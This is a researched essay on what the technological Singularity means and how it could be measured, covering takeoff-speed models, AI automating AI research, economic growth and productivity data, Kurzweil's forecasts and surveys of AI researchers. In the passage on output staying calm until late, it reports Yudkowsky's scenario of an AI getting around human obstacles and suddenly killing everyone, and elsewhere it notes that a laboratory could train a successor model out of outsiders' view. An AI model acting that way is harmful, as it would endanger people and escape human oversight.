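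The three types may also follow one another. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues call "bumpy", a rapid software explosion runs out after about a thousandfold gain, and slower explosions involving chips and factories come later. On the growth definition, it would then be unclear whether the Singularity was the software explosion or the later ones. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited. On this view, Vinge's hard takeoff of less than 100 hours would be almost impossible unless AI first found a much faster way to train its successors.

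Money also links the growth of machine intelligence to the outside world. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. A laboratory that sold nothing would have to fund its research some other way, so withholding models from the public might slow their growth.

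### AI systems at work on AI research

None of these models shows that a runaway has begun. Researchers do use AI to build AI. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see the AI as an ordinary tool, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

OpenAI's internal use of AI has grown quickly. By the company's figures, its coding agents overtook its research staff in total working time only in the summer of 2026, and by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, although OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would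 take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

People still direct the work. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measurements, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. This is Thorstad's third objection, and OpenAI accepts it despite having strong reasons to want faster research.

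A more direct test is whether AI systems have good judgement about research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well they choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports back. Each attempt can use 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

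The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before then.

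This looks like the acceleration that the growth equation describes, but another measure of the same experiments does not show it. Models are rapidly getting faster at matching the experts, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how long the models took to reach them, doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant change of pace. Judging whether AI research has begun to run away requires choosing between these measures.

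The models also succeeded without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But none of the human experts' submissions had such a component either, so the tasks may not have given anyone much reason to invent something. The result suggests that much progress is possible without invention, but it doesn't show how much.

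Other features of the test probably overstate the models' ability. The problems have clear scores that take minutes to compute, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to work out what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. They did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, which is hard to measure because experts disagree about which problems are. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 choices between proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 per cent of the time.

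Better judgement would shorten the time researchers spend on experiments in each generation, but not the final training run. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the AI Futures Model, a computer model for forecasting AI progress. This raised the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to choose experiments. This use of "singularity" fits the growth definition, because all of the acceleration could take place inside a laboratory.

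They also applied their result to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI's current contribution to research was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Adding better judgement about experiments makes the loop sustain itself over most of the plausible range of values, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If people still receive a third of the research budget, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it if experiments take up more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

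Full automation is therefore the development to watch for. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he did not expect it in 2026. He thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably at first as a demonstration with a model well behind the frontier. A laboratory could do this without releasing either model, and outsiders would learn of it only when the laboratory chose to tell them.

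## Economic tests: how fast output grows and how fast AI is adopted

One good reason to judge the Singularity by its effects is that nobody could hide an economy that doubled in a year, whereas a laboratory can keep a training run secret. Another is that intelligence has no agreed scale, so a measure of capability may have an asymptote only because of how engineers defined it. Economic output is easier to measure, because statistical offices publish figures several times a year and it consists mostly of things people were willing to pay for. It is also closer to what people usually want to know when they ask about the Singularity, which is whether their work and their country will still be recognisable afterwards. Checking More's 1998 prediction that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually requires a measure of this kind.

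### Christiano's doubling test

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern on other scales, such as a doubling over eight years before a doubling over two.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 per cent. The world economy usually grows by about 3 per cent a year, so 19 per cent would be far faster than any global growth people have lived through. In a slow takeoff, they would have four years of growth at that rate before the first year of 100 per cent. In a fast takeoff, growth would rise from ordinary rates to 100 per cent so quickly that output would not double in the years between.

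"Slow" is a confusing word for this. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* explains that it means smooth, not long. A smooth takeoff might even bring powerful AI sooner, because useful early systems would help people build later ones.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff for two reasons. A slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the best version, so people build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would also affect the world nearly as much. So before anyone has AI that can make the economy grow by 100 per cent a year, somebody should have AI that can make it grow by, say, 50 per cent. He guessed that the gap between the two would be years, not months or decades. He thought the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

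The usual counterexample is chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like human brains but who have had almost none of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, whereas companies improve AI to make it useful. This is a good answer, but it does not rule out thresholds at which a small improvement has a large effect. A lorry that drives itself for 99 per cent of the journey still needs a driver in the cab, so most of the saving comes only when it can also drive the last 1 per cent.

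Daniel Kokotajlo, in research for the AI Impacts project, looked for times when world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The years after 1300 come close. Output doubled between 1300 and 1600 and had not doubled between 100 and 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the case does not technically count. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later doubling was presumably recovery.

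Christiano proposed his test to classify takeoffs, not to define the Singularity, but it gives the deployment definition a threshold that people can check, which it otherwise lacks. Someone who takes the Singularity to be a large change in human affairs could date it from the first one-year doubling of world output or, more cautiously, from the first four-year doubling.

### Output may stay calm until late

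The decisive event could happen while output still looks normal. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that is not. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until it is about to overtake the rest. The technology could then improve gradually even though the rise in output looked sudden.

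Christiano replied with a similar calculation. He assumed that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is what AI produces plus what people produce. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. By then, total output has more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff just counts as slow. The table extends this to faster AI growth and assumes that human output grows by 3 per cent a year.

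| AI's output multiplies each year by | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Total growth over the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 per cent | 119 per cent | Slow |
| 4 | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | Fast |
| 10 | 11 per cent | 26 per cent | Fast |

In each of these three cases, AI's output multiplies by a constant factor every year and never jumps, yet two of the three count as fast. In the last case, the economy grows by an average of only 6 per cent a year for four years and then doubles in one year, so someone watching only output would get little warning.

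Christiano first gave a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance. In this exchange he raised that to between 40 and 50 per cent, though he put most of it on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He still expected several things to slow a takeoff down. People and AI produce more together than separately, so AI should raise output earlier than the calculation implies, and doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the pace of research while chips stayed scarce. He also expected that whether a takeoff counted as fast would depend on how one values AI's work in AI research relative to other mental work, and so on whether progress inside the laboratory counts as a change in the world.

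Yudkowsky went further in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, saying that he expected world output to stay on its usual path until an AI suddenly killed everyone. One of his reasons was that the obstacles to faster growth are often not technical. People can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. Only an AI that could get around the bureaucracy would make a visible difference, and by then it would be very dangerous. If he is right, no economic test would detect the event. This counts against output as a measure but not against the deployment definition, because everyone's death would be a large change in human affairs.

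In a milder example from history, power changed hands long before world output grew unusually fast. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear who would control much of the planet. But world output was still close to its ancient trend, and its growth sped up markedly only in the nineteenth century.

Output can also be a poor gauge of how much has changed. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI makes cheaper and half on things it does not. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the cost of a basket of both falls from $100 to $55. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. Measured by the number of such baskets people can afford, output rises by 82 per cent in the first case and by 100 per cent in the second, although the technology is a thousand times better in the second.

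Some researchers therefore measure takeoff by what AI could do. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It gives this period a 50 per cent chance of being shorter than three years and a 25 per cent chance of being shorter than one, if the second kind of AI arrives by 2100, but calls these estimates far from robust. The measure belongs with the growth definition because this takeoff would be complete once AI could do every cognitive task, even if it was not used for any of them.

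The order of events also affects which dangers people face first. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* says that in a slow takeoff, AI would cause large economic and probably social changes before it became superhuman. Governments would have experience with AI by the time the worst risks arrived, but they might also still be coping with the upheaval. The essay concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but is not safer in every respect. In a fast takeoff, growth figures would not be a reliable signal for governments to act.

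### Hanson's growth modes

A doubling in one year sounds absurd to most economists, since rich economies have grown by a few per cent a year since good records began. Hanson responded by looking at a much longer period. In IEEE Spectrum, he described history as a few long eras of steady growth, separated by brief transitions to far faster growth. He called those transitions singularities.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
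|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60-fold to 250-fold |

The last row comes from dividing the figures above it. Hanson's estimate was a week to a month. The difference probably comes from his more technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the version of the model he preferred, the economy is still in the middle of a slow transition to an industrial mode with a doubling time of about six years, not fifteen. Starting from six years, he got a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

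The forecast is less precise than it looks. Hanson's June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision gave a figure of weeks, and the abstract of a later version, in which Hanson said that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, gave one of days. There was little new history between versions to explain the change. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and only two earlier transitions are available to extrapolate from.

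It is also uncertain whether there were separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history. Hanson tested one such curve, a hyperbola like von Foerster's, which reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for his three-mode curve. But the three-mode curve was much more flexible, and most of the early data are guesses about how many people were alive.

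Hanson's reason for expecting another transition is more persuasive than the curves. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so human labour is the scarcest thing in the economy. Most inventions improve one small sector and do not relieve that shortage. Machines that could do most mental work would end it, because factories could make them far faster than families can raise workers, and their price would fall as quickly as the price of computers. Hanson added that his forecast required only machines about as clever as people and did not depend on how fast machine intelligence improved.

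In a labour explosion like the one Ord describes, the world economy might double every month even if no mind were more intelligent than a clever human. We could therefore measure an enormous change in output without knowing whether superhuman intelligence caused it.

Hanson had not always thought a new technology could do this. In *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Finney quoted an earlier essay in which Hanson concluded that the world economy is slow to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Finney asked how he reconciled the two views. The best reply is probably that computers made workers more productive but did not replace them, so people still limit how fast output grows. If so, AI's effect on growth depends on how completely machines can replace workers.

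Hanson's model implies that even a sudden transition can begin long before it affects total growth. The early sign would be a small part of the economy already growing at the future rate. He found a possible example in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double, and output later caught up with the journals' pace. AI companies are a candidate in 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that firms producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But as Hanson acknowledged, many fast-growing industries simply slow down once they are large.

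He calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the length of the eras, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Two years later it might be a million times larger. By Christiano's test, that would be slow or fast depending on how much the economy grew in those first three years.

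### Narayanan and Kapoor: invention, products, adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect nothing like this. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide the spread of a powerful technology into stages, and they expect the last one to take a long time however quickly the first one goes. A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with lawyers:

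- Invention is a new capability, such as the next version of a large language model.
- Innovation is a useful product built on it, such as a better tool for legal research.
- Diffusion is the slow social process by which law firms in general come to use the tool.

The slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* talk further divide diffusion into early adoption, when individuals make simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around it. He also stressed that tests of a model do not show whether products based on it are useful. According to Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor regard most progress in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation and hardly any diffusion.

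These stages are the best way for either side to keep the definitions apart. The growth definition concerns invention, while the deployment definition begins with innovation and is fully met only by diffusion. A laboratory can announce a breakthrough every month while hospitals, courts and factories go on much as before, and people can point this out without denying that the breakthroughs are real.

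Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots almost at once, which seems to contradict the claim that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this and other criticisms in a follow-up in September 2025. According to daily.dev's summary, they answered that instant access to a tool is not the same as meaningful integration. A solicitor who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter has adopted AI in one sense, but the firm still bills, checks and argues as it did before. The distinction is sound, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because someone who expects slow diffusion can always require more before counting integration as "meaningful". They would do better to name the level of use that would prove them wrong.

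Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI systems. A machine that runs companies better than their managers does not sound normal, and if it also outperformed people at all other intellectual work, it would meet the growth definition of the Singularity. Narayanan could accept that and still say the transformation would be gradual, because each company would have to decide whether to trust the machine.

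In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the 2025 follow-up, he and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean mild or predictable. Cars and social media also had effects that nobody foresaw, because such effects arise from how people and a technology interact. AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. They therefore reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's effects can be predicted from its capabilities. They trace their disagreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman within a few years, to different assumptions about cause and effect.

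*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, makes the objection that their answers do not meet. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is right, because a process with an asymptote and one without may look almost the same early on, and so may a normal and an abnormal technology. Past technologies also spread only as fast as people could install them, retrain for them and write rules for them. If AI systems can do much of that work, the record of electricity and computers is a weak guide to how fast AI will spread. It is a better guide where customers, regulators and voters must consent, because more capable software does not by itself shorten the wait for consent.

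### Data centres and American output

By late 2026 there were figures to set against these arguments. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who once chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, which already exceeds the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. To estimate how different the economy would be without the boom, he used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, a system of 284 equations.

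By the third quarter of 2026, spending on the data-centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. This spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces, so imported equipment is added as investment and then subtracted as an import. Share prices rose during the boom, which also led people to spend more. Together, the data-centre spending and this extra consumer spending raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

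A year earlier, Furman had published a much larger figure. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth. Both figures can be right, because the older one is the total for a category of spending, with no adjustment for imports or for what else would have grown. Furman said at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have expanded more.

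The newer figure is the better estimate of what the boom changed, though it comes from a single model. In *What If?*, Furman warns that this model tends to show small responses, partly because it captures real offsetting effects and partly because its numbers come from calm periods.

Furman left out any gain in productivity from AI. The 0.3 per cent comes from people pouring concrete, installing servers and spending their wages, and it would be the same if the finished machines did nothing. Because the estimate reflects spending on AI rather than what AI produces, even a much larger number would not have been evidence for the Singularity under either definition.

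### Output per hour

Productivity is a more relevant measure, since it should rise if AI helps people get more done. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years. The next table compares this growth with Christiano's thresholds and with Furman's forecast from July, which Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

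| Growth a year | Time to double | What grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | 47 years | Output per hour, in Furman's starting point |
| 2.1 per cent | 33 years | Output per hour, late 2026 |
| 2.5 per cent | 28 years | Output per hour, in Furman's forecast |
| 10 per cent | 7 years | Output per hour, in some Silicon Valley hopes |
| 19 per cent | 4 years | World output, Christiano's first threshold |
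| 100 per cent | 1 year | World output, Christiano's second threshold |

The comparison is rough because Christiano's test concerns world output, not one country's output per hour. But no plausible adjustment would close the gap between 2.1 and 19.

AI may have contributed little even to the 2.1 per cent. Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and in November he called the signs of a productivity effect debatable. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses a stricter measure, total factor productivity. Its growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, so a technology that made the whole economy more efficient should raise it. After adjusting for firms working their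 existing staff and machines harder, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent.

There is a good reason why it might not do so yet. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) described heavy investment before any measurable gain as typical of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are eventually used by nearly every industry. Furman told Feng that firms fall into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI and have not yet benefited. Most make little use of it. Perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a great deal. He thought productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved again, since firms use only a small part of what the models can do.

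If he is right, the figures are better evidence about firms than about models. In the autumn when output per hour was growing by 2.1 per cent, the best AI models chose experiments in AI research more efficiently than human experts did. The productivity figures are good evidence that no economic transformation had happened in the United States by then, but they are almost no evidence about how intelligent the machines in the laboratories were, so they cannot be used to show that an intelligence explosion had not begun.

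### From writing code to releasing software

National statistics cannot show where the gains disappear between the model and the economy. Software is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of nearly every step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools.

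The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and tracked how the two diverged. They could not compare users with non-users, because the non-users might have been using other AI tools without the economists knowing. They checked that the pairs had been on similar paths beforehand, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to see whether it produced false effects. A developer may still adopt a tool just when a busy project begins, and matching on past activity cannot fully remove that problem.

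They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the person; and agents that work alone on a task. The next table gives the combined effect.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
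| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. These two figures are not quite comparable. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Without them, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is still far more than releases did.

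Demirer and colleagues explain it by weak links. People still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and launch it, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. The economists put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version shows how strong a limit this is. Let X be the supply of code and H the human effort at the later stages, give both equal weight, and set both to 1 before AI arrives. Output is then

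Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent when X rises to 2.8 and by 26 per cent when X rises to 10. An unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more.

In the same equation, if AI also takes over reviewing and launching, so that X and H both rise to 10, output rises tenfold. An economy with weak links can therefore show little effect from enormous improvements in AI, then change abruptly when AI takes over the last human stage. The small rise in releases fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change will be gradual, but it fits equally well with the view that output will change little until late and then rise sharply.

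The number of new apps in four large app stores grew after the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's store but hardly at all in SourceForge, an older site for free software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether people need time to discover good ones.

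Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. This is a serious gap under the growth definition, because such software includes the code a laboratory uses to train its next model. That code could multiply without adding any releases on GitHub or apps to a store.

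## Dated forecasts: Kurzweil's two dates and the surveys of AI researchers

Ray Kurzweil expects a computer that can do anything a person can do by 2029, and the Singularity in 2045. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to be created by 2030. Their dates for the Singularity are at least fifteen years apart mostly because they used the word for different things, and their forecasts for the machines themselves are much closer. Many later forecasts appear to conflict for a similar reason.

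### What fills Kurzweil's sixteen years

Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he had made the 2029 prediction in 1999. He said that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He said they would also reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant that a computer could do basically anything a human can.

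His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, puts several steps between that machine and the Singularity. According to Penguin's summary of the book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and make dramatic new interventions in the human body possible. By 2045, people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI, and that connection is the Singularity. In a Publishers Weekly review, Kurzweil is quoted as expecting engineers "aided by superhuman AI" to build the interfaces, which will add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the brain's outer layer.

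Someone who defines the Singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence would therefore date it to the 2030s on Kurzweil's account. He dates it to 2045 because people first have to apply the superhuman machines to medicine and engineering, and then use what the machines help design. His date depends on deployment, even though he measures the result as growth in intelligence.

Kurzweil has given different figures for the size of that growth. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog for The Times of Israel, quotes his 2005 definition, "an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions", and his 2024 definition, in which intelligence expands "millions-fold". Kurzweil called the 2024 version "the core of my definition of the Singularity". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes another version, in which people multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold".

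A trillionfold increase takes about 40 doublings, a billionfold increase 30 and a millionfold increase 20. At one doubling a year, the largest and smallest figures would be reached twenty years apart, yet the date stayed the same. The 2024 book kept both 2029 and 2045 (JD Supra, 2024). The figures may measure different things, such as the intelligence of the whole species in one case and of a single person in another. But if the forecast's main quantity can shrink by a factor of a million without changing the date, the date is not obviously derived from that quantity.

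AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs where 2045 came from in the 2005 book. The argument counts computing power:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
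4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶.

If spending stays at $10¹², the computers built in a single year of the mid-2040s would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is probably where "a billion fold" comes from. In this argument, machines match the capacity of all human brains more than ten years earlier. Kurzweil places the Singularity at the later point, when machines far exceed human capacity, though he could have chosen the earlier one.

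The last step is the weakest. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double roughly every five months. Moore's law is usually stated with a doubling time of about two years. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shorten, but his 2045 date depends heavily on how much. Computing power is also a poor guide to when people will have their brains connected to it. An implant needs clinical trials, surgeons and willing patients, and better AI can speed up some of that work more easily than the rest.

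The 2045 claim does not specify how many people must be connected. Penguin writes that people "will be able to" connect their brains, which might be true once a single patient has done so. Multiplying "our" intelligence suggests that a large part of humanity has connected. Decades could pass between the first patient and widespread use, and Kurzweil's record does not show which to expect by 2045. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

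### Müller and Bostrom's separate questions

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided the word altogether when they surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that terms such as "singularity" would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Then they asked three separate questions:

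- By what year would such a machine exist with a probability of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, if science continued without major disruption?
- How likely was it that, within 2 years or 30 years of that, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions"?
- How good or bad would the overall impact on humanity be "in the long run"?

They sent the questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. The table gives the median answers.

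| Group | Responses | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2048 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 15 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 5 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
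| All | 170 | 2040 | 10 per cent | 75 per cent |

The combined figures lean towards the views of people who had attended conferences on AGI, because they were the largest group. They were also by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow, while the most-cited authors gave it only even odds within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom also warned that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their survey's overall median of 2040 was about 27 years ahead.

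This survey is more useful here than many later ones because it asks separately about matching people and surpassing them, which allows for a gap between the two. Few respondents expected the fast takeoff that Vinge thought most likely. But respondents gave no date for the impact on the world. On average, they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 per cent, without specifying whether the change would take a week or a century.

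### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Different subsets answered each of two questions about machines that outperform people at everything.

One group dated "high-level machine intelligence", now defined more strictly than in Müller and Bostrom's survey. It meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group dated the "full automation of labor", the point when it would be possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded work for which being human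 is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 per cent chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 per cent chance, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The occupation question, which produced the 2116 date, is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. A machine that could replace every surgeon would count even if every hospital refused to use it. The survey therefore doesn't support treating 2047 as the date of the Singularity on the growth definition and 2116 as the date on the deployment definition, or the 69 years between them as the time society needs to adopt the machines.

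The two dates do not fit together, in fact. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they cannot explain it. If both questions describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect. They suggest several possible causes:

- Only the task question told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption.
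- Researchers who got the occupation question had first dated the automation of lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious.
- They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

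If the last explanation is right, part of the gap reflects an expected delay in deployment, but nobody can tell how much. The gap had already appeared in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their average forecast gave the full automation of labour even odds only after 122 years, while their answers to the task question pointed to about 2061.

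Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates. Half the researchers were given probabilities and asked for the years, and half were given years and asked for the probabilities. The first method put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves both require judgement. The answers are therefore much less precise than the single year 2047 suggests.

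Strictly, both questions concern when a machine will be feasible, not when one will be built. For the survey's list of 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. If the word has the same meaning in these two questions, such a machine could be feasible by 2047 without anyone having built it.

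### Even odds on an explosion

Grace and colleagues also asked about 300 of the researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The survey described the argument this way: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median researcher gave the argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct.

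Other subsets, of similar size, estimated how likely two results were once high-level machine intelligence existed:

| Result | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |

These medians for the speed of the process had hardly changed since 2016. Over the same period, researchers had moved their dates for its start, the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, by more than a decade.

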